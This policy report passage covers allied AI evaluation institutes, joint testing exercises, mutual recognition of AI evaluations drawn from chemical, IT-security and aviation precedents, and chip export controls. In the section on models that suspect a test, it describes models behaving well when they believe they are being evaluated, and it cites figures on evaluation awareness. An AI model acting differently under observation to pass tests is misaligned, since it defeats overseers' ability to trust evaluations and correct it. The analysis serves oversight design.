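AISI can still offer Washington free testing that it wants. When British testers find a serious flaw in an American model, the operators of American networks don't have to discover it themselves. That may have helped Narayan's case. It also suggests that an allied club should put its testing arrangements in writing while relations are good, with an agreed limit on any American head start, such as 14 days. A fixed head start would meet the stated security concern and let AISI plan its work. Britain currently has only Washington's reported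 withdrawal of a request that it could make again.

### The Network and its exercises

A larger group of institutes, the Network, has been working on common methods since November 2024. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. In December 2025 the members replaced "Safety Institutes" in the name with "Measurement, Evaluation and Science". Britain became coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

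Members have different aims for joint testing. NIST says CAISI takes part to promote innovation, reflect American values and counter authoritarian influence, and that it will advocate for US interests there. The British announcement presents testing as a way to build public trust and encourage AI adoption. Both aims are compatible with better measurement, and neither requires members to regulate developers.

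The Network's first joint exercise, held in San Francisco in November 2024, used Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta had released for anyone to download. Testers from the United States, Britain and Singapore led it. They could run the model on their own machines without anyone's permission, which is one way to avoid depending on developers. However, most of the strongest American models cannot be downloaded, so institutes learn how to test from this kind of exercise but learn little about frontier models.

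The second exercise, which covered ten languages, tested whether models that refuse harmful requests in English also refuse them in other languages. Singapore, Japan and Britain led it, and institutes and government offices from Canada, the EU, France, Kenya and South Korea took part, according to *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (Australian Department of Industry, 2025). Australia contributed with the help of researchers from five outside organisations. The United States is not on the list of participants.

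The testers gave two open-weight models more than 6,000 translated prompts in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. The prompts covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property, and attempts to bypass a model's safeguards. Both a language model and human reviewers judged the answers. The effectiveness of the safeguards varied between languages and kinds of harm, and so did the reliability of the automated judge.

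An unreliable judge can make a model look safer in the language where the testing is worse. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to 20% of prompts in both English and Telugu. If the judge misses 5% of the harmful answers in English and 30% in Telugu, it will report rates of 19% and 14%. Literal translations are also a problem, because they may describe a crime in words that no speaker would use. The participants concluded that evaluators needed translations suited to each culture, clearer guidelines for human reviewers, and more thorough checks on the instructions for automated judges.

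The third exercise, on AI agents, accompanied a meeting in Vancouver in July 2025. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) describes two strands. Singapore led the one on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the one on cybersecurity. The Commission's AI Office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity tests. The participants tested a mix of open and closed models on tasks from public benchmarks.

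The institutes were more interested in the methods than in the scores, and they did not intend the exercise to rank models. The most useful result for harmonization is that small changes in the design of an evaluation can significantly change the outcome. For example, suppose an agent succeeds at a hacking task one time in five. A laboratory that allows one attempt will report a success rate of 20%. A laboratory that allows ten attempts, and counts the task as solved if any of them works, will report 89% (1 − 0.8¹⁰). Both figures are correct, but the first is closer to what a casual user would see and the second to what a patient attacker could do.

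Laboratories can also differ in many other ways when they test agents. One may stop the agent after 50 steps and another after 200, or one may supply a web browser and the other may not. In a fraud test, no money is stolen whether the agent refuses to help or tries to help and gets stuck, so a scorer who looks only at the outcome will count incompetence as safety. If two allied countries each set a legal limit on the same benchmark score without agreeing on these details, the same model could pass in one country and fail in the other.

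### The San Diego principles and the Seoul guidance

Members drew on this experience in San Diego in December 2025. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists the eight areas of agreement that members published in February 2026.

| Area of agreement | What an evaluator should do |
|---|---|
| Clear objectives | Decide what the evaluation is for before designing or running it |
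| Transparency | Report methods and choices so that others can repeat the work |
| Suitable settings | Choose between a model's best performance and its performance in expected use |
| Quality assurance | Check the results, for instance by reading transcripts, even on a small budget |
| Separate reporting | Describe each evaluation, and the effort to draw out the model's abilities, on its own |
| Readable findings | Make the main results clear to people who aren't specialists |
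| Validity | Estimate the uncertainty and test under realistic conditions |
| Languages and cultures | Allow for safeguards that work differently in different places |

Most of this is ordinary good science, and it would prevent some serious misunderstandings, including about uncertainty. A model that solves 20 of 40 tasks scores 50%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 35% to 65%. A government that set a limit at 55% couldn't tell from this test whether the model was above or below it. Narrowing the interval to five points either way would take about 400 tasks, and hard, realistic tasks are slow to write. Sharing tasks between institutes would help, provided they didn't leak into training data.

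The members also left open whether an evaluation should start from a theory of how a capability would cause harm, and what evaluators should test first when they can't test everything. They did not settle how much evaluators should publish if the details could help someone misuse a model, how flexible report templates should be, or how to test a whole AI system, including its tools, instead of the model alone.

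UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that three members have since published answers. Canada's institute argued for as much openness as possible, but would withhold datasets on weapons and hacking and the details of successful attacks on safeguards. Singapore's institute explained how to build realistic environments for testing whole systems, and combined fixed rules, automated judges and human reviewers for scoring. France's INESIA recommended starting with light tests and going further only where they pick up a signal. Its first step is to ask who will use the result, for what decision, and which findings would change what happens next.

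The Network finished its first best-practice document in time for a meeting in Seoul in July 2026. The guidance is for third-party evaluators and covers four tasks: choosing objectives and benchmarks; generating and scoring a model's answers in ways that make results comparable; improving a test in stages until it draws out what the model can do; and running the evaluation, including keeping proper logs and finding errors. It would help two laboratories notice a difference in method, such as giving a model one attempt rather than ten, before they disagreed about the model. Members plan to address agents next.

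The document builds on NIST's guidance for automated benchmark tests, and NIST had already observed that the San Diego consensus reflected much of CAISI's work. The United States thus strongly influences how its allies test models, even though it held some of those models back two months after Seoul. This influence may help harmonization, because Washington is more likely to accept an allied standard that begins with an American text, and American developers already know that text.

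### Britain and Canada

Britain and Canada renewed their AI security partnership on 13 October 2026. Under the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), the two governments will collaborate on compatible technical standards, share more information about frontier risks, and hold regular exchanges on capabilities and evaluation methods. They can share sensitive reports through the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance that also includes the United States, Australia and New Zealand.

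The governments will be "exploring" staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations, a weaker commitment than the 2024 memorandum's plan for at least one joint test. Their work on standards is meant to help countries recognise each other's security practices, but countries would need a separate agreement to legally accept each other's test results.

Information-sharing could be useful if one institute lost access to a model again. A Canadian tester who had seen the model could warn British colleagues about a dangerous capability. But a developer can make access conditional on secrecy, and both institutes get most of their frontier models from the same few American companies. If Washington asked those companies to withhold models from both countries, the institutes would have little to share. The partnership gives Canada and Britain more freedom with open-weight models and with Cohere, the Canadian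 developer.

### What shared testing saves

All seven members of the US-led club in the earlier comparison belong to the Network, so its institutes could do that club's testing. If each of the seven governments required a two-week pause in training for its own evaluators, seven pauses in a row would stop the cluster for 14 weeks and cost about $470 million, at the earlier estimate of $67 million per pause. One shared evaluation would take two weeks and cost $67 million. The seven teams could also avoid most of the delay by working at the same time, but the developer would have to brief all of them and protect its secrets from each, and taxpayers would fund seven sets of similar tests.

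Governments don't yet require the duplicate tests that joint testing would avoid, so a single compulsory test would add to a developer's current costs, although by much less than seven would. Shared testing makes a future training requirement less expensive to meet. That could be decisive for a requirement involving pauses, because delay loses a developer customers outside the club.

Joint testing does much less to make monitoring and expert review cheaper, since they cost a developer the same whether one government requires them or seven do. Institutes could reduce those costs by finding and publishing cheaper methods, though that is more research than testing. AISI has started doing this with its Engineering Playbook, one of the tools that members showed in Seoul.

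A test of a finished model reveals little about how the developer monitored it during training, so joint testing also barely raises the chance of catching a company that breaks a monitoring rule (*d* in the developer example). It would raise that chance more if the institutes could test partly trained models and inspect training logs, as AISI's proposed embedded experts might.

Even a perfect test wouldn't put any of the developer's profit at stake (*s*), because members of the Network don't have to act on a bad result. The EU can act through the AI Act, and the US government has shown that it can restrict a model. Most other members can only publish the finding or contact the company. INESIA's advice to begin with the decision a test should inform therefore applies to governments as well as evaluators. Allies could agree, for example, that a developer must halt reinforcement learning when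 a partly trained model passes a certain score, and may resume only once a monitor is reading the model's reasoning. The institutes' results would then inform a decision that affects the developer, which would give it a reason to train differently.

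## Mutual recognition of AI evaluations

A government can base a decision on a foreign institute's test only if its own law lets it accept the result. Under mutual recognition, countries accept each other's tests, certificates or rules in place of their own. Governments already do this for chemicals, computer security products and aircraft, though how much they accept varies widely by field.

### Data, certificates and whole rules

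Suppose British testers have examined a frontier model, and the developer also wants to sell it in Canada. The Canadian regulator could accept the test data and judge for itself whether the model is safe enough. It could accept a certificate from a British-approved assessor that the model meets a safety standard the two countries share. Or it could treat compliance with British law as compliance with Canadian law, even where the two laws differ.

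| What Canada accepts | What Canada has to trust | What Canada still decides |
|---|---|---|
| Test data | The testers followed the stated method and reported every result | Whether the results are good enough |
| A certificate | The assessor is also skilled and independent, and Britain supervises its assessors | Which models need a certificate, and (with Britain) what the standard is |
| Compliance with the whole rule | British law also gives similar protection, and Britain enforces it | Whether to keep the arrangement |

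For training requirements, accepting another country's data or certificates solves only part of the problem. If Britain requires a monitor to read every transcript from reinforcement learning, and Canada requires experts to review a sample, the developer has to do both, even if the two governments freely share their findings. The developer avoids doing both only if the countries adopt the same rule or one accepts compliance with the other's rule in place of its own. The second option takes the most trust, because if Canada relied on Britain's rule and Britain relaxed its enforcement, Canadians would lose protection too.

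### Chemical safety data

Companies test pesticides, medicines and industrial chemicals for safety before they sell them. Under the OECD's Mutual Acceptance of Data system, they don't have to repeat the tests for each country. A 1981 decision requires governments to accept another country's data if the laboratory followed the OECD's test guidelines and its principles of Good Laboratory Practice (OECD, *Chemical Safety and Biosafety Progress Report*, 2021). The OECD (2015) describes Good Laboratory Practice as a quality control system for how laboratories plan, perform, monitor, record and report their studies.

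A laboratory that tests whether a pesticide harms fish, for example, follows a guideline on the method and keeps records that let an inspector reconstruct the study. A regulator abroad can't then demand the same study again, but it can still use the study to ban the pesticide, because it has accepted only the data, not the conclusion.

The OECD's *Good Laboratory Practice and Compliance Monitoring* describes a system in which each country inspects its own laboratories and other countries evaluate its inspectors on site. *Being signed up to the OECD Mutual Acceptance of Data agreement* (2019), by inspectors at Britain's medicines regulator, the MHRA, stresses that the OECD decisions legally bind member countries. A country outside the OECD joins provisionally and becomes a full participant once its inspection programme passes an OECD evaluation. Seven have done so, including Argentina, Brazil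 and India.

The OECD estimates that the system saves around €309 million a year and also reduces animal testing. These savings are small for an industry with yearly sales in the trillions of euros, so an AI club shouldn't expect recognition alone to greatly reduce developers' costs.

The Network's principles on objectives, reporting and quality checks already give AI a rough counterpart to Good Laboratory Practice. AI has much less that corresponds to the test guidelines, which specify how to test for a particular hazard. Until allied institutes agree on one way to measure a model's hacking ability, for instance, a regulator that accepts foreign data will have to check whether the foreign test measured the same thing as its own.

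### IT security certificates

The Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement covers certificates for products such as firewalls and operating systems. A licensed laboratory examines the product, and a national body reviews the laboratory's work and issues the certificate. Common Criteria has seven evaluation assurance levels, from EAL1 to EAL7, with higher levels requiring a more thorough examination.

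Members recognise each other's certificates only up to EAL2, according to *Recognition of CC (Common Criteria) certificates in the context of the CCRA* by BSI, the German cybersecurity agency. The main exception is a certificate based on a collaborative protection profile, a detailed set of requirements that governments, laboratories and manufacturers write together for one type of product. The previous arrangement, from 2000, went up to EAL4, so the members narrowed recognition in 2014.

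At EAL2, the laboratory tests the product, studies a basic description of its design, and looks for weaknesses that an attacker of modest ability could exploit. At EAL4, it also examines source code and attempts more difficult attacks. The result depends more on the evaluators' skill and patience, so two competent laboratories are more likely to disagree. Manufacturers are also wary of showing source code to foreign laboratories, and few governments want to rely on another state's judgment for the products that protect their secrets. The members wanted results that other laboratories could reproduce, and a detailed common profile makes that easier than a general instruction to be thorough.

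A smaller group of European countries recognises much higher levels for products such as smart cards, where their laboratories have long used the same methods. An AI club could likewise have broad recognition for routine tests and a smaller group that recognises open-ended attacks on a model. It could also admit countries without testing laboratories. According to Common Criteria's *News and Events*, Cyprus joined the arrangement in August 2025 as a "certificate consuming" participant, meaning it accepts certificates but doesn't issue them.

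### Aircraft certification and the 737 MAX

Aviation regulators rely on each other's safety decisions, even though a mistake can kill hundreds of people. The GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that American and European certification are largely similar, partly because of a 2008 agreement that lets each regulator streamline its checks of the other's approvals. When the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies an American aircraft, its European counterpart, EASA, can concentrate on new features and differences between the two sets of rules.

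EASA examined the Boeing 737 MAX this way before approving it in 2017. It looked closely at the new engines, the electronically controlled wing spoilers and the cockpit displays. Boeing had also added MCAS, software that could push the aircraft's nose down based on a single sensor's reading. EASA's *Boeing 737 MAX Return to Service Report* (2021) says that nobody had adequately highlighted MCAS to the agency as a new or critical function. Boeing had classed an unintended MCAS movement as a "major" failure instead of a hazardous or catastrophic one, which allowed a less rigorous analysis. Crashes in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019 killed 346 people.

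An international panel found that the FAA did not know enough about what MCAS did either, and had limited involvement in overseeing it, according to AIN's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019). EASA was relying on the FAA, which was relying on Boeing employees to carry out delegated certification work, and the panel found "undue pressures" on those employees.

EASA grounded the aircraft in Europe on 12 March 2019, a day before the FAA did so in the United States. It then insisted on certifying Boeing's design changes itself and reviewing safety-critical systems that the agreement had left to the FAA, as AIN's *Ky Warns Max Crisis Could Alter FAA-EASA Relationship* (2019) reported. During this extra work, EASA found that, in addition to the known fault, a failure in one bundle of wires could drive the tail stabiliser out of control. The original certification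 should have eliminated this risk under existing rules.

Patrick Ky, then head of EASA, told the European Parliament that the agreement had steadily reduced European involvement in American projects. "We have stopped this trend," he said, according to AIN's *EASA To Strengthen Safety Reviews of U.S.-certified Aircraft* (2021). Closer review would also apply to Canadian and Brazilian products. The agreement survived, and Ky later called such agreements "a very good framework" in an interview with Aviation Week. The Europeans still relied on American certification, but more selectively.

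An AI agreement should let the second country choose part of what it examines. A developer's list of novel features will omit any feature the developer has not recognised as dangerous, as Boeing's list did.

Recognition can also come under political pressure. In January 2026, President Trump threatened to decertify Canadian-built aircraft unless Canada approved several Gulfstream jets. Canada certified the remaining models in February (Bloomberg's *Canada Greenlights All Gulfstream Jets After Trump Threats* (2026)). It did so even though, according to Newsday, the FAA itself had flagged concerns about ice in the fuel system and had given two of the models only conditional approval. Canada may have had good technical reasons, but the timing makes it hard for others to be sure.

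### Seven steps for a frontier model

An AI agreement could combine parts of all three precedents.

1. Members agree on a common threshold for which models need an evaluation, probably combining training compute with a test of capability. Otherwise one country would have no evaluation to pass on when another needed it.

2. They agree on a test protocol. It fixes the tasks, the number of attempts, the tools, the hours of expert work and the points during training at which testing happens.

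3. They accredit assessors and check each other's accreditation. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that CAISI certify private assessors in the United States, and that common standards make audits usable across jurisdictions. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a critique of that plan for the Institute for Security and Technology, replies that no real pool of qualified auditors exists yet. With only about five frontier developers, she argues, government testers might be quicker to set up and easier to keep independent.

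4. The developer gives the assessor secure access to the partly trained model and the training logs, on premises where nobody can copy the model's weights. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) makes the case for access that is deep and persistent, with evaluators based inside the company.

5. The assessor sends a full confidential report to the regulators of every member, and the public gets a shorter version. The developer may correct errors but can't remove findings. Current practice is looser. When Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed that company's analysis for METR, Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part. It redacted nothing, but a foreign regulator needs a guarantee that doesn't depend on the developer's restraint.

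6. Each of the other governments accepts the report, asks questions or refuses it with reasons, all within a fixed time. Somebody has to decide what happens if a regulator misses the deadline. OpenAI would let the developer release the model. Khan points out that the safeguard would then be weakest when the regulator was busiest, and suggests a limited extension instead.

7. The assessor re-examines the model after a significant change. The agreement has to define "significant", for example as a set amount of further reinforcement learning, access to powerful new tools, or the removal of a safeguard.

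### One model, two countries

Suppose Britain and Canada both require an evaluation halfway through reinforcement learning for the hypothetical model from the comparison of compute thresholds, which was trained with 6.3 × 10²⁵ operations. Training stops for two weeks while the assessors work, which costs $67 million in idle chips by the earlier estimate, and each evaluation costs another $4 million in staff and computing. Under mutual recognition, Britain evaluates the model, and Canada spends $500,000 reviewing the report after training has resumed.

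| | Two tests, one after the other | Two tests at the same time | One test, recognised by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause in training | 4 weeks | 2 weeks | 2 weeks |
| Idle chips | $134 million | $67 million | $67 million |
| Evaluation and review | $8 million | $8 million | $4.5 million |
| Total | $142 million | $75 million | $72 million |
| Outside teams with access to the model | 2 | 2 | 1 |

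Mutual recognition halves the cost of testing if two countries would otherwise have tested one after the other, but saves only about 5% if they would have tested at the same time. The countries could therefore get most of the financial savings just by agreeing to test at the same time.

The stronger argument is that testers are scarce. If five developers each produce six versions a year that need a two-week evaluation, a country that tests them all itself needs 60 weeks of a team's time each year, which is more than one team has. Two countries that divide the work need 30 weeks each.

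Suppose the British assessors find that the half-trained model solves 30% of a set of hacking tasks. Britain requires extra monitoring above 35% and Canada above 25%. If Canada accepts only the British data, it will demand the extra monitoring, and the developer, which is training one model for both markets, will have to provide it for the whole training run. If Canada also accepts Britain's rule, training will continue without the extra monitoring at a level that Canadian law treats as dangerous. A certificate avoids this conflict, but only because the two governments have to agree on a single limit before anyone can issue one. Having to settle that disagreement early is probably an advantage for a club that wants a common training requirement.

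### Tester effort and model updates

The hacking score in this example depends partly on how hard the testers worked. Suppose a model has a dangerous skill that its safeguards hide, and a team has a 4% chance of drawing it out on each day of testing. The team would find the skill in 18% of five-day evaluations and 80% of 40-day evaluations. If one team tested for five days and another for 40, both could honestly report that they found nothing, but a regulator should trust the 40-day report far more.

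France and Germany recognise each other's "fixed-time" security certificates, which are based on laboratory evaluations done within a set period. Under ANSSI's *BSZ CSPN Mutual Recognition Agreement*, the two countries try to keep their level of assurance consistent and comparable. An AI certificate could state how many days, what access and how many attempts the assessor had. This would make certificates comparable but not reassuring, because a criminal who steals a model can work on it indefinitely.

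Some weaknesses of testing remain even with more effort. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, an opinion piece on the OECD's website, cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report's finding that current evaluations often fail to predict real-world performance. When an evaluation fails in this way, every country that accepts its result adopts the same error.

Updates are a further difficulty because a model, unlike a chemical, often changes after it has been tested. The developer may train it further, connect it to new software or loosen its safeguards within weeks. Aviation regulators have faced a similar problem. Boeing applied to certify the MAX as an amendment to an existing approval, and EASA found it a major challenge to decide which modern and which original requirements applied to the fourth generation of an aircraft from the 1960s.

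A series of small changes can add up to a large one without triggering a rule that applies to each change separately. Suppose a new evaluation is required when further reinforcement learning adds 10% to a model's training compute. A developer that makes five updates of 4% each adds about 22% in total, but no single update reaches the threshold. The agreement should therefore measure change since the last full evaluation rather than since the previous version.

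### Models that suspect a test

Alignment evaluations test for bad intentions instead of dangerous skills. One might give a model a chance to disable its monitor, for example, and record whether the model does so. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. If a model behaves well only when it suspects it is being tested, it would look safe in such an evaluation.

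*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses a second measure, which concerns whether the model acts on the possibility of a test as well as considering it. In its own audit of the model, Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal states and linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But cheema points out that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how the awareness had changed the model's behaviour, or even in which direction.

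Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of situations it takes to be real and in 0.1% of those it suspects are tests. If it is suspicious in 96% of test cases, a British assessor will see misbehaviour in about 0.3% of all test cases. A Canadian team that repeated the test would get about the same figure. Duplicate testing protects a country against an assessor's carelessness but not against an error that every assessor shares, so evaluation awareness weakens national testing about as much as it weakens mutual recognition.

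Assessors could report separately on the cases in which the model showed no suspicion, but that would leave only 40 out of 1,000 cases. If the model behaved well in all 40, its true rate of misbehaviour in such cases could still be as high as 7%, at 95% confidence. Good behaviour in 1,000 such cases would lower that upper limit to 0.3%. The model may also have been suspicious in some of the 40 cases without writing it down.

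Records of training are less exposed to this problem. Whether a monitor read every transcript in a given week doesn't depend on what the model believed at the time. Apollo Research lists four claims that a developer should be able to support. The first is that training gave the model no incentive to subvert its developers, which an assessor can investigate by examining the training tasks and logs. Allies might therefore find it easier to recognise each other's inspections of training than each other's judgements of a model's character. They would still need to know that the monitor could interpret what it read, and AISI finds that several of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening.

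### Choosing the most lenient assessor

Mutual recognition makes regulatory arbitrage possible. If a certificate from any member is valid in all of them, a developer can take its model to whichever assessor is easiest to satisfy, and the weakest assessor sets the standard for every member.

Suppose a club has four assessors. Three miss a dangerous capability 10% of the time, and the fourth misses it 40% of the time. If the club assigned assessors at random, dangerous models would pass 17.5% of the time. If developers chose their assessor and knew which one was lenient, the figure would rise to 40%. Developers could also hire several assessors and show regulators only the most favorable result. With three assessors that each miss the capability 20% of the time, at least one would pass the model in 49% of cases if their mistakes are independent.

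Hardly any officially accredited frontier AI assessors exist, so nobody has had the opportunity to do this with them, and the danger is a forecast. It is based on an ordinary conflict of interest. Khan notes that the developer would choose and pay its own auditor, and suggests rotation and independent selection as remedies. A government institute doesn't need the developer's fee, but it may be lenient towards a national champion. An assessor could also be lenient by accident. If its test environments look artificial, models will recognise them more often and behave better, and developers will notice that its reports are more favourable.

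The simplest protection is for member countries to set a minimum number of days, attempts and staff that every assessor has to meet. This removes the crudest differences between assessors but can't guarantee their skill, and developers that pay for their own evaluations will tend to buy exactly the minimum. Developers also need to be required to register each evaluation before it starts, so that they can't hide a bad result.

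Peer review can directly test how well assessors find dangerous behaviours. The club could send each assessor the same ten models, each with a dangerous behaviour planted by another institute, and investigate any assessor that missed three or more. An assessor that misses 40% of such behaviours would fail this check 83% of the time. One that misses 10% would fail it 7% of the time, which is tolerable if failure leads to an inspection rather than automatic expulsion. Building convincing planted models would be expensive, and assessors would have to believe the models were ordinary work, because they would try harder than usual if they knew they were being tested.

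Members also need a right to suspend recognition, for cases that the floor and the reviewers miss. EASA could ground the 737 MAX on the evidence without waiting for Washington, though the Gulfstream dispute shows how a government might abuse such a right. To limit the damage from abuse, the agreement could let a member suspend one assessor, or one kind of test, on written technical grounds, and the other members would review the suspension within 30 days. The agreement should also settle what happens to certificates the suspended assessor has already issued. When the Common Criteria countries narrowed their arrangement in 2014, they went on recognising older certificates, according to BSI. Doing the same for AI would be risky if the assessor was suspended for missing something dangerous.

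### Openings in current law

Allied institutes already cooperate without accepting each other's evaluation results. In May 2026, AISI announced an agreement with its Australian counterpart to collaborate on best practices in evaluation and share research findings. Britain and Germany issued a joint statement in June. Neither announcement commits a regulator to rely on a foreign test.

California has gone further for one duty, the reporting of serious incidents. Under SB 53, the state's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are substantially equivalent to California's, or stricter. A developer that declares it will follow the designated federal text satisfies the state duty as long as it meets the federal standard. If it violates that standard, it also violates California's law. The office must withdraw the designation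 if the federal text stops qualifying.

Under this clause, California recognises a whole rule, though on a small scale. The design is worth copying because the state keeps its power to penalise developers and can withdraw through an exit built into the clause. But the clause covers only incident reports, which are much easier to compare than training practices, and only federal texts, so California couldn't use it to accept European or British reporting. Even the federal option has little use while the White House keeps its testing framework unpublished.

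EU rules leave room for mutual recognition in the choice of evaluator. The code of practice that accompanies the AI Act calls for signatories to use qualified independent evaluators for models with systemic risk, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer has searched and found nobody suitable. The criteria are expertise, information security and confidentiality, so a British or American evaluator can qualify. One report could then support a developer's case both in Europe and at home. The European Commission doesn't have to agree with the report, and it can order its own evaluation.

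A developer that hasn't signed the code must show the Commission that it complies by other adequate means. It could include a foreign evaluation in that evidence, but the Commission would decide case by case. Some high-risk AI systems, such as some facial recognition systems, need an outside conformity check. The Act already lets an assessor from a non-EU country do this check if that country has an agreement with the Union. This provision doesn't cover general-purpose models, but European legislators could adapt its wording.

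Public purchasing may be the easiest route to mutual recognition for the United States. OpenAI proposes that US federal agencies stop using frontier systems that haven't undergone a "recognized safety evaluation", but doesn't specify whose evaluations would count. Congress could define the term to include evaluations by accredited assessors in countries that accept American evaluations in return.

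## Aligning allied export controls

A club could also require an evaluation before a developer receives its training hardware. Frontier training takes tens of thousands of AI chips, and allied countries control most of the steps in making them. Several of these countries already restrict what their companies sell to China, which gives some evidence of how allies behave when a common rule costs their own exporters money.

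### Why one country's controls are rarely enough

The Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* counts more than 50 points in the chip supply chain where a single region holds over 65% of the world market. Some are famous, such as TSMC's factories in Taiwan, but others get less attention. Chip designers depend on software from a handful of companies, most of them American, and ASML's lithography machines depend on two German suppliers, Zeiss and Trumpf.

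The number of countries an export control needs depends on whether other countries sell the same product. A chip factory needs lithography, etching and deposition (laying down thin films of material), so a country with a monopoly on the equipment for any one of these steps can stop the whole factory. ASML has never delivered an extreme ultraviolet lithography machine to China, because the Dutch government has withheld a licence since 2019. In etching and deposition, the American companies Lam Research and Applied Materials compete with Tokyo Electron of Japan, so if Washington alone stops sales, Chinese factories can buy from Tokyo Electron instead. Selling what another country's controls have withheld is called backfilling.

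Suppose Chinese factories buy $6 billion of etching equipment a year from American companies, the United States bans the sales, and Japanese companies replace half of them. The American companies lose $6 billion in sales, but the factories go without only $3 billion of equipment. In general, if foreign suppliers replace a fraction *b* of what a country withholds, that country's companies lose 1/(1 − *b*) dollars of sales for every dollar of equipment denied. They lose $2 per dollar denied if *b* is 50%, and $5 if it is 80%. The foreign suppliers also earn profits that they can spend on improving their products.

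Allies have worked out chip controls in smaller groups because Russia can block new controls in the Wassenaar Arrangement, which decides by consensus. The Arrangement's 42 member countries use it to coordinate export controls on weapons and on goods with both civilian and military uses.

### Licences, lists and foreign products

An exporter of a controlled item has to apply to its government for a licence. In the United States, the Commerce Department considers the item, the destination, the customer and the intended use. It reviews some applications with a presumption of denial and others case by case. It currently reviews applications to sell Nvidia's H200 chip to Chinese customers case by case, but still does not allow sales of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips to them.

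The department also keeps an Entity List of foreign organisations. A supplier needs a licence to sell a listed company even goods that unlisted companies in the same country can buy without one. A listed company may then buy through a subsidiary or a shell company, so officials have to keep adding names.

The most powerful American tool is the foreign direct product rule, which extends US export law to certain goods made abroad with American technology, software or equipment, even if they contain no American parts. In 2020 Washington used it against Huawei, the Chinese electronics company. TSMC made Huawei-designed chips in Taiwan with American tools, so it needed an American licence to fill Huawei's orders and stopped taking them. A separate "de minimis" rule covers foreign goods that contain American parts, usually when those parts exceed 25% of the value. The product rule applies only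 to the products, destinations and customers that Washington specifies, so Elcano Royal Institute overstates its reach by describing it as covering goods made with even a minimal amount of US technology.

Foreign companies obey the rule because the United States can cut them off from parts and software they need. ASML, for instance, makes its light sources in San Diego. The rule therefore lets Washington block a foreign competitor's sale when it could otherwise only ask for help. The competitor's government may resent this, and the competitor has a reason to design American technology out of its products.

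### The Netherlands and Japan follow, 2022–2023

On 7 October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of advanced AI chips and equipment for making advanced chips. It also barred Americans from supporting advanced Chinese chip factories without a licence. The Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump’s ‘Pax Silica’ needs to succeed* describes these controls as coordinated with the Netherlands and Japan, but Dutch and Japanese rules did not take effect until 2023.

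| | United States | Japan | Netherlands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the controls | 7 October 2022 | 23 July 2023 | 1 September 2023 |
| Days after the American start | – | 289 | 329 |
| What they covered | AI chips, chipmaking equipment, and work by Americans at advanced factories | 23 types of chipmaking equipment | Newer immersion lithography machines and some deposition equipment |
| Did they name China? | Yes | No | No |
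| Could the country's own engineers still service equipment at advanced Chinese factories? | Only with a licence | Largely yes | Largely yes |

Immersion lithography is the generation before extreme ultraviolet. It prints through a film of water, and a factory can make fairly advanced chips with it by exposing each layer of the chip several times.

ASML's results for 2023 show what happened to its sales of machines to China as the Dutch rule approached.

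| Quarter of 2023 | China's share of ASML's machine sales | Approximate value |
|---|---|---|
| January–March | 8% | €0.4 billion |
| April–June | 24% | €1.4 billion |
| July–September | 46% | €2.4 billion |
| October–December | 39% | €2.2 billion |

No American company makes lithography machines that compete with ASML's, so these sales were not backfilling for withheld American ones. Chinese factories were probably stockpiling before the rules tightened. ASML said it was filling orders from 2022 and earlier after customers elsewhere had postponed deliveries. Both explanations can be true. Sales stayed high in the last quarter partly because the Dutch government had licensed some shipments until the end of the year.

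Tokyo Electron is a better test because it competes with American companies. China accounted for about a quarter of its sales in the year ending March 2023 and over 40% the following year. But Lam Research, an American company, also earned 48% of its revenue in China in the third quarter of 2023, despite the American controls. All these companies were selling large amounts of equipment for older kinds of chips, which the controls mostly did not restrict. The sales figures are therefore good evidence that buyers used the delay to stock up, but weak evidence that Japanese companies took business the Americans had given up.

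Two differences remained after the Dutch and Japanese rules took effect. First, the Dutch controls began with ASML's NXT:2000i and left out two earlier immersion models that can also help make advanced chips. In October 2023 the United States extended its own law to those models when bound for certain Chinese factories, by lowering their de minimis threshold from 25% to zero. The Dutch government took over the licensing in September 2024. The second difference was servicing. Lithography machines need regular maintenance and spare parts, so a country that controls servicing has some power over machines its companies sold years ago. American officials pressed both allies to restrict servicing.

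In December 2024 the United States expanded its foreign direct product rule for chipmaking equipment but exempted countries with comparable controls, including the Netherlands and Japan. This works much like mutual recognition, because a government that adopts a similar rule can license its own companies' exports. A club could offer the same arrangement for training requirements.

### The MATCH Act

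Congress is considering a harder approach to the remaining differences. The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act would restrict ASML's and Tokyo Electron's sales and servicing in China, and would give partner governments 150 days to align their controls. The Dutch took more than twice as long in 2023, even though they broadly agreed with the policy.

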